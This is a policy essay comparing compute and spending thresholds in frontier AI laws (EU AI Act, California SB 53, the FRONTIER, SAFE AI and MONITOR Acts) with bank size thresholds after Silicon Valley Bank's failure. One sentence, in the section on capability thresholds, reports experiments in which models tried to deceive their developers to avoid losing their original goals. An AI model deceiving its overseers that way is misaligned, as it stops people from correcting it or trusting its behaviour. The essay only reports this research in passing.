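Indexing can be routine when the stakes are low. Regulators already adjust the loan size above which certain consumer-credit disclosures no longer apply. This threshold will rise about 4% in January 2027, from $73,400 to $76,300, and lenders learn the new figure a month in advance.

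### How many models will the compute thresholds catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the European and US thresholds. They projected developers' total training compute, then divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They gave each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to increase every year.

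They then tried a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their middle forecast for the number of models covered stayed between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because the larger figures are running totals, while 14 to 16 is the number for a single year, or about 60 over four years. A running total rises even if developers release the same number of models every year. The range of 14 to 16 also covers only the middle forecasts and leaves out the uncertainty around each one.

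By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 115 by the end of 2028, just above the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching the top of the range, 306, would take almost 80 new models a year.

Outsiders can't say with confidence which path the count followed in 2026, because the leading developers keep their compute totals secret. Epoch estimates that only a handful of models, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, exceed 10^26, far fewer than the 45 at the low end of the forecast for 2028. The true number is probably higher, because several companies have had the money and chips for larger runs since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

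The forecast may also be too high because it assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among large and small models much as they did before. OpenAI departed from that pattern with GPT-5, as did the Chinese developers whose strongest models took less than 10^25 operations to train. If others do the same, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected. A low count of this kind should not reassure regulators much, since it would mean that a larger number of capable models would fall outside the rules.

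The number of models can grow without the number of regulated companies growing. A developer that releases ten frontier models in California has to publish ten reports but only one safety framework. The number of regulated companies could still grow, because the price of a training run of a given size falls by about a third a year as chips improve. A run of 10^25 operations that costs $14 million now would cost about $6 million by the end of 2028.

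### Two errors that need opposite corrections

Regulators can correct a bank threshold for both inflation and economic growth by raising it. A compute threshold is harder to adjust. Lawmakers would have to raise it as training runs grow to keep the number of regulated models small, but lower it as methods improve to keep covering models with a given level of ability.

The table shows how a threshold of 10^26 operations would change over two years under each aim, if each year the largest training runs grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third.

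| Aim | Change each year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number simple and predictable | None | 10^26 |
| Stay at the same distance from the largest run | Multiply by 5 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Keep catching models of the same ability | Divide by 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After only two years, the thresholds needed for the second and third aims differ by a factor of 225, so no single index could serve both. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the threshold should identify the newest and largest models or every model that can do a particular kind of harm.

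### A threshold that follows the frontier

A threshold set relative to the largest training run suits the first of these purposes. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, it sits at 10^26 operations when that run takes 10^27, and rises to 5 × 10^26 when a run reaches 5 × 10^27. The rules still cover few enough models for a small government office to examine properly. Nobody has had time to study these models' abilities, so an official may learn more from an hour spent on them than from an hour spent on an older design.

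The main weakness of a threshold that follows the frontier is that a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, remains dangerous after someone trains a larger model. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model trained at today's frontier would fall below a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run after about 17 months. If methods also improve threefold a year, then after about ten months a developer could match that model while staying below the threshold. This would take about 25 months if the threshold were fixed at one-tenth of today's largest run. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore gives governments less warning before a new ability spreads to unregulated developers.

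Bank thresholds are less vulnerable to this problem because a bank's risk depends partly on its relative size. A bank that grows more slowly than the economy becomes less important to it, since other banks can more easily absorb its customers and losses. An AI model's capability relative to the frontier affects its risk only to the extent that defences improve as the frontier advances. If newer models help companies fix their software, for example, an older model becomes less useful to an attacker. We shouldn't expect defences to improve in this way against every kind of harm.

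The largest training run is also hard to measure. Based on the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run in September 2026, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, but with that estimate's margin of error, it could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27. A secret run might also be larger than Grok 4's. If the true record were 2.5 × 10^27, as the earlier trend implied, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 and GPT-5 would be below it.

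Developers would also lose some of the certainty that a fixed threshold provides. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations could not tell whether the rules would apply without knowing how much compute its competitors had used. Officials could reduce the problem by collecting compute totals in confidence and publishing one threshold for the coming year, as they do for consumer credit. Every large developer would then have to report its totals, which California does not currently require.

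### Who may change the number, and how fast

Since no formula can choose between these aims, much depends on who has the power to revise a threshold.

| Threshold | Who decides | What has to happen | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion and $250 billion in the 2018 act | Congress | Both houses pass a bill and the president signs it | Years; eight between Dodd-Frank and the 2018 act |
| $700 billion and the Fed's other tailoring thresholds | The Fed's Board | Proposal, public comment and a final vote | 14 months from proposal to effect in 2018–2019 |
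| 10^25 operations in the EU | The European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
| 10^26 operations in California | The state legislature | Yearly recommendation, then a bill | Usually the 1 January after the bill passes |

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are regulations it adopts under powers granted by an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can also withdraw the power. The Commission can therefore move much faster than Congress while remaining answerable to elected politicians.

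The act gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes large runs affordable for more companies, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare small developers. The act does not rank the two, so the Commission would have to decide which matters more.

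The same flexibility can weaken a rule. The Fed used its discretion in 2019 to relax more than Congress required, and in 2026 it was preparing to use that discretion again. An agency that can quickly lower a compute threshold when methods improve can raise it just as quickly when companies complain. Indexing protects against this because it leaves officials nothing to decide each year, but it needs a statistic that everyone accepts. Government statisticians publish nominal GDP every quarter, and no bank can do much to influence it. But published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. After one year, an index based on them could lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 or to 3 × 10^23, depending on which study the law named.

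California's procedure is the slowest of the AI procedures. Its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Even if the legislature acted on them that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, when the evidence behind it would be at least a year old.

Under SB 53, the department should also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A threshold relative to the largest run would do badly on all three as long as compute totals stay secret. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, so far as that fits the act's purposes. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill without overriding California's law, the department might next recommend lowering the state's threshold tenfold.

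## Would other triggers work better than one measure of size?

Raising or lowering a threshold changes how many firms it covers, but it does not make size a better proxy for risk. A bank can be dangerous without being very large, and a model can be highly capable without a very large training run. Lawmakers could measure something other than size, or let officials choose which firms to cover.

### Warning signs in a bank's accounts

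The 2019 tailoring rule already adds four measures to total assets, but none of them moved Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) out of Category IV, because it never reached $75 billion on any of them. One of the four, short-term wholesale funding, also has a lower threshold, which would have made SVB subject to the 70% version of the liquidity coverage ratio in October 2023, seven months after it failed. The Fed calculated that SVB would have met that requirement.

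The Fed chose these measures to identify complex banks and banks that borrow heavily from professional lenders. SVB's weaknesses were simpler. It grew very fast, nearly all its deposits were above the insurance limit, and its bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Officials could have based a trigger on any of these, using data from the quarterly Call Report, which includes estimates of uninsured deposits from banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

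| Possible trigger | When it would have flagged SVB | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| $75 billion on one of the Fed's other measures | Never | Simple banks that depend on uninsured deposits |
| Assets up more than 50% in a year | By the end of 2020 | Risky banks that have stopped growing |
| More than half of deposits uninsured | Probably before 2020 | Banks whose main problem is bad loans |
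| Unrealised bond losses above half of capital | By autumn 2022 | Banks whose bonds have not yet lost value |

SVB's assets grew by more than 60% in 2020 and by about 85% in 2021, so a growth trigger would have flagged the bank at least six months before its average assets crossed $100 billion. An examination at that point could have helped, because the specialists who looked at SVB's liquidity in August 2021 found basic faults within weeks. The earlier start would have made much less difference for a stress test with a long waiting period.

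A bank can also stop growing while it is still at risk. SVB's assets peaked in early 2022, while its bonds were losing value, so under a trigger based only on the past year's growth, the bank would have left the stricter rules before it failed. Those rules would have to last for some years after the growth ended. A growth trigger would also catch mergers of two steady banks. Synovus, for example, nearly doubled in size on paper when it joined Pinnacle.

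The share of deposits that are uninsured is closer to the cause of the run than asset size is. On its own, though, this trigger would also catch a tiny bank with a few large business customers, and the big custody banks that hold cash for pension funds. Adding a minimum dollar amount would exclude the tiny bank. A bank could avoid the trigger by spreading each large deposit across a network of other banks, so that every piece falls within the $250,000 insurance limit. This avoidance is useful, because customers whose money is fully insured have little reason to run. By contrast, a bank that sells loans to stay below a $100 billion asset threshold may be no safer afterwards.

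Knowing how SVB failed makes it easy to find a trigger that would have caught it. A fair test would also count the sound banks each trigger would have flagged and the other failures it would have missed. More data alone would not have been enough, because supervisors already knew of SVB's unrealised losses and did not act on them in time. An automatic trigger would have helped mainly by imposing a duty without waiting for supervisors to act.

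Regulators' main proposal after the failures kept asset size as the trigger. In July 2023 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC proposed requiring every bank with at least $100 billion in assets to subtract unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds from its capital. They never adopted that version.

Two other plans did use uninsured deposits. In November 2023 the FDIC decided to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature by charging banks in proportion to their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. In May 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said regulators were considering whether larger banks should keep cash and collateral ready at the Fed equal to a fraction of their uninsured deposits.

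A duty of this kind grows smoothly. If the fraction were 40%, a bank with $50 billion in uninsured deposits would need $20 billion ready, and one with $51 billion would need $20.4 billion. No bank would gain much by staying just below a particular figure, although the duty would still begin abruptly at the size cutoff for "larger banks". The method suits duties that come in amounts, such as capital and liquidity. It is harder to apply to the duties in frontier AI laws, because a developer either publishes a safety framework or doesn't.

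### Covering the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI law apply to large developers instead of particular models. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. They point out that American law often uses such entity-based thresholds in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

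They begin their case against compute thresholds with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Many people had expected OpenAI's next major model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A threshold based on spending would have covered OpenAI itself, and therefore any model it released.

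Ball and Ramakrishnan also list cases in which lawmakers would need a new rule to settle what counts as training compute. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, its everyday use might count as training. In their most difficult case, a company uses a model above the threshold to automate most of the research behind a new design, then trains a second model with that design and stays below the threshold. Lawmakers could treat the second model as if it were also above the threshold, but they would then have to decide how much of the research the first model must have done.

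Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states might answer these questions differently, because each has several reasonable answers. The same model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not in another, even if both states' laws used the same number.

Some dangers are also not tied to any one model. For example, someone could steal a newly discovered training method, or an insider could sabotage a developer's safety systems. A law that covers the company can address these dangers directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow some requirements for individual models, but only as part of broader rules for the developer.

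The evidence on compute supports them on one important point. Research spending is probably a better guide to which companies will build the next leading system than any one model's compute, because it includes the experiments that a legal compute total for a single model mostly leaves out.

Spending is a worse guide to who can copy that system. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A threshold that covers only those firms would leave out developers that spend less and whose models are a few months behind, including developers that train on a leading model's answers. Spending thresholds also become outdated, much as compute thresholds do, because better chips and methods let a company reach a given capability with a smaller budget. A fixed dollar amount therefore gradually misses more of the companies that can reach that capability.

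A threshold based on spending alone would also catch the wrong companies. A carmaker could spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model. A developer could argue that some of its engineers and chips serve customers instead of research, and company accounts rarely list AI research separately. An accountant could check that claim against payrolls and invoices, which is more familiar work than checking a count of operations. American officials would find it harder to check a developer whose books are in another country.

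Applying AI rules to companies instead of individual models solves the problem of deciding which model to count, but lawmakers still need a measure that tracks the danger. American bank law has always applied to companies, and its size thresholds still put Silicon Valley Bank in the lowest tier of stricter rules.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the bill's tiers by saying the government should not regulate every AI developer the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

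The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses compute to determine which companies it covers and money to determine how much each must do.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | No test | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
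| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess its safety |

A company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to fall in the higher tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan is therefore only partly right when it describes those tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

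The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company records it in its accounts. So a developer cannot shrink its total by treating $1 billion of chips as a long-term investment and spreading the cost over later years.

On the first day of each month, the company adds up its own and its affiliates' figures for the previous 36 months. A developer that spent $200 million, $300 million and $600 million in three successive years meets the spending test for the large tier with a total of $1.1 billion, although it never spent $1 billion in one year. A company that spent $1 billion in two months would meet the test on the first day of the next month. The four-quarter average for banks, by contrast, delays the entry of a fast-growing bank. Once the act has been in force for about a year, a company that becomes a large developer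 has 90 days to publish its framework.

The bill's definition of an affiliate needs to be fixed. It refers to control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading might leave out a parent company that owns the developer directly. That could allow a group to split its spending among several companies, which including affiliates is supposed to prevent. California's definition doesn't have this gap.

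### Rich developers with nothing to sell

The June draft had a more serious gap. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it required more than $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier, whereas state laws use revenue only for their higher tier. ArcaMax reports that the draft's large tier began at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A developer with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would have had no duties. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* was generally favourable to the draft but criticised this exemption, and named Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Revenue shows that a company can afford to comply, but so does a large research budget. A laboratory that keeps its most capable model for its own use may also be harder for outsiders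 to watch than one that sells access.

The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue test from the lowest tier but kept it in the other two. The table compares four hypothetical developers, each with revenue and spending spread evenly over three years. It also includes Anthropic's June proposal, which would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations and have either high revenue or high research spending.

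| Developer | Revenue, three years | AI spending, three years | Largest model | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales | None | $6 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Young company with few sales | $90 million | $6 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
| Established company with efficient methods | $30 billion | $40 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
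| Low-cost imitator | $30 million | $90 million | 6 × 10^24 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory with no sales would have to report critical incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would have to publish a report on its model only if it released the model. If companies had to meet either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of both, this laboratory would fall in the large tier. So would companies with high revenue and modest AI spending, but only if they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

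The established company is exempt because both higher tiers include only frontier developers. A company that has never used more than 10^26 operations on one model has no duties, however much it spends. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than that. Because the bill still depends on the compute of a single model, it is not the entity-based law that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. None of the three approaches covers the low-cost imitator, even if its model is as capable as Kimi K2.5.

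The bill also makes its thresholds hard to correct if they are too high. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold if those advances called for it. The restriction protects small developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them, but those developers could still lobby for a higher threshold.

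### Licences and limits on growth

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill.

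The bills differ mainly in what they require before a release. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval first, as a drug company does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and would require models to meet federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards and, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent organisations for assessments.

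Hashim and colleagues focus on what regulators could do under each bill, not on which companies each would cover. But coverage matters more when the duties are heavier. If a law wrongly includes a harmless model, writing a transparency report takes its developer some staff time, while a licence requirement could delay the model for months. If the law wrongly leaves out a dangerous model, nobody has to approve it. A licensing requirement that began at 10^26 operations would also give developers a much stronger reason to undercount their compute than California's law does.

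The SAFE AI Act would take growth into account, which no current threshold in AI law does. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require a company to limit how fast it increases its models' capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. The office could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

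A limit on resources would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, because officials could look at purchases of chips and computing time. But it might miss the most important change, because a company's models could quickly become more capable without any increase in its spending if they found much better training methods. A limit on capabilities would catch this, but only if the company and the regulator agreed on a test and ran it often enough.

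*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as designed to adapt as the technology changes. That flexibility would matter from the start, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times larger by then.

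### Measuring capabilities or users

Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California's governor, sort AI thresholds into four types, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's performance or the model's impact, such as how many people use it. They compare the types by how early someone can determine the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. They regard training compute as the most attractive measure of cost at present, but think it usually works best combined with other measures.

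A capability threshold would avoid many of the errors of a compute threshold. Of the six models whose compute and scores appear earlier, a threshold of 145 on Epoch AI's capability index would cover Grok 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and leave out GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b. The EU's compute threshold instead covers GPT-4 and leaves out DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

A high general score still does not show that a model can help somebody make a weapon, and a model with a lower score might have been trained specifically on biology. A law could instead use tests of dangerous skills, but the results would depend on how the tester ran them. In the earlier example, a model solved a problem 20% of the time when given one attempt, and solved it at least once 89% of the time when given ten. If the legal threshold were 50%, the model would fall below it with one attempt and above it with ten.

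Developers know their models best and can test them most cheaply, but they have a reason to get a low score. A government laboratory or an independent evaluator would be more credible, but it would need access to the model and enough skilled staff. Whoever runs the test, the result comes too late to protect the model from theft during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous. In some experiments, models have tried to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, but it is uncertain whether they would do the same in ordinary use. A law that took effect only after researchers agreed would do little to help the government resolve the disagreement.

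The number of users measures some harms better than others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the damage depends on how many people ask for it, so a threshold like the EU's 45 million monthly users for online platforms makes sense. But a single attacker can do great harm with a model that has few users, and a user threshold would miss that model. It would also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

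Counting users is easy when everyone has to log in to the developer's website. It is harder when another company builds the model into its product, because that one customer may bring in a million people whom the developer never sees. Nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

### Letting officials decide

A legislature can also let a regulator use judgement on one side of a threshold. The Fed can restore the enhanced standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and the European Commission can designate AI models below 10^25 operations.

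The EU's AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, including the model's number of parameters, training data, test results and number of registered business and individual users. The Act sets no fixed formula for combining these indicators. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A company must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

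Both powers could cover cases that a fixed number misses. The Fed could have used its power on SVB from June 2021, and the Commission may be able to use its own on Kimi K2.5 if the model is available in Europe. But the Fed never used its power to restore the standards, even though it had far more information about SVB than the Commission is likely to have about a model.

Officials have reasons to hesitate before issuing an order against one firm. They must make findings that the firm can contest, other firms may complain that they could be next, and the officials look heavy-handed if the danger does not appear. Similar caution delayed SVB's new supervisory team.

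The federal government currently exercises more discretion over new AI models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of the Trump administration's existing practice of requiring approval before a release. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Congress has not passed a law that defines which models need approval, what officials must find before they refuse it, or how a developer can appeal.

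This approach lets officials review a model like GPT-5 whatever its training compute. But a developer cannot check in advance whether it needs approval, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials favour one company over its rival. A new administration could also abandon the practice without asking Congress. Published criteria would reduce these problems, though each precise criterion would be another threshold that companies could try to avoid.

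The emergency powers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act show how a law can limit arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

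These safeguards do little to address the risk that the Secretary fails to act. An outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still do nothing. Only very large developers would have such an assessor. The power also covers only frontier developers, so it would not reach a dangerous model from a company that had never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

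A legislature can reduce the harm from inaction by choosing what happens when officials do nothing. In 2018 Congress ended the automatic standards for bank holding companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets and let the Fed bring them back. It could instead have kept the standards and let the Fed exempt safe companies one by one. SVB's parent would then have become subject to them in June 2021 unless the Fed exempted it, although some requirements would still have had waiting periods. The drawback is that each of the 11 companies in that range when the act passed would have had to wait for the Fed to exempt it.
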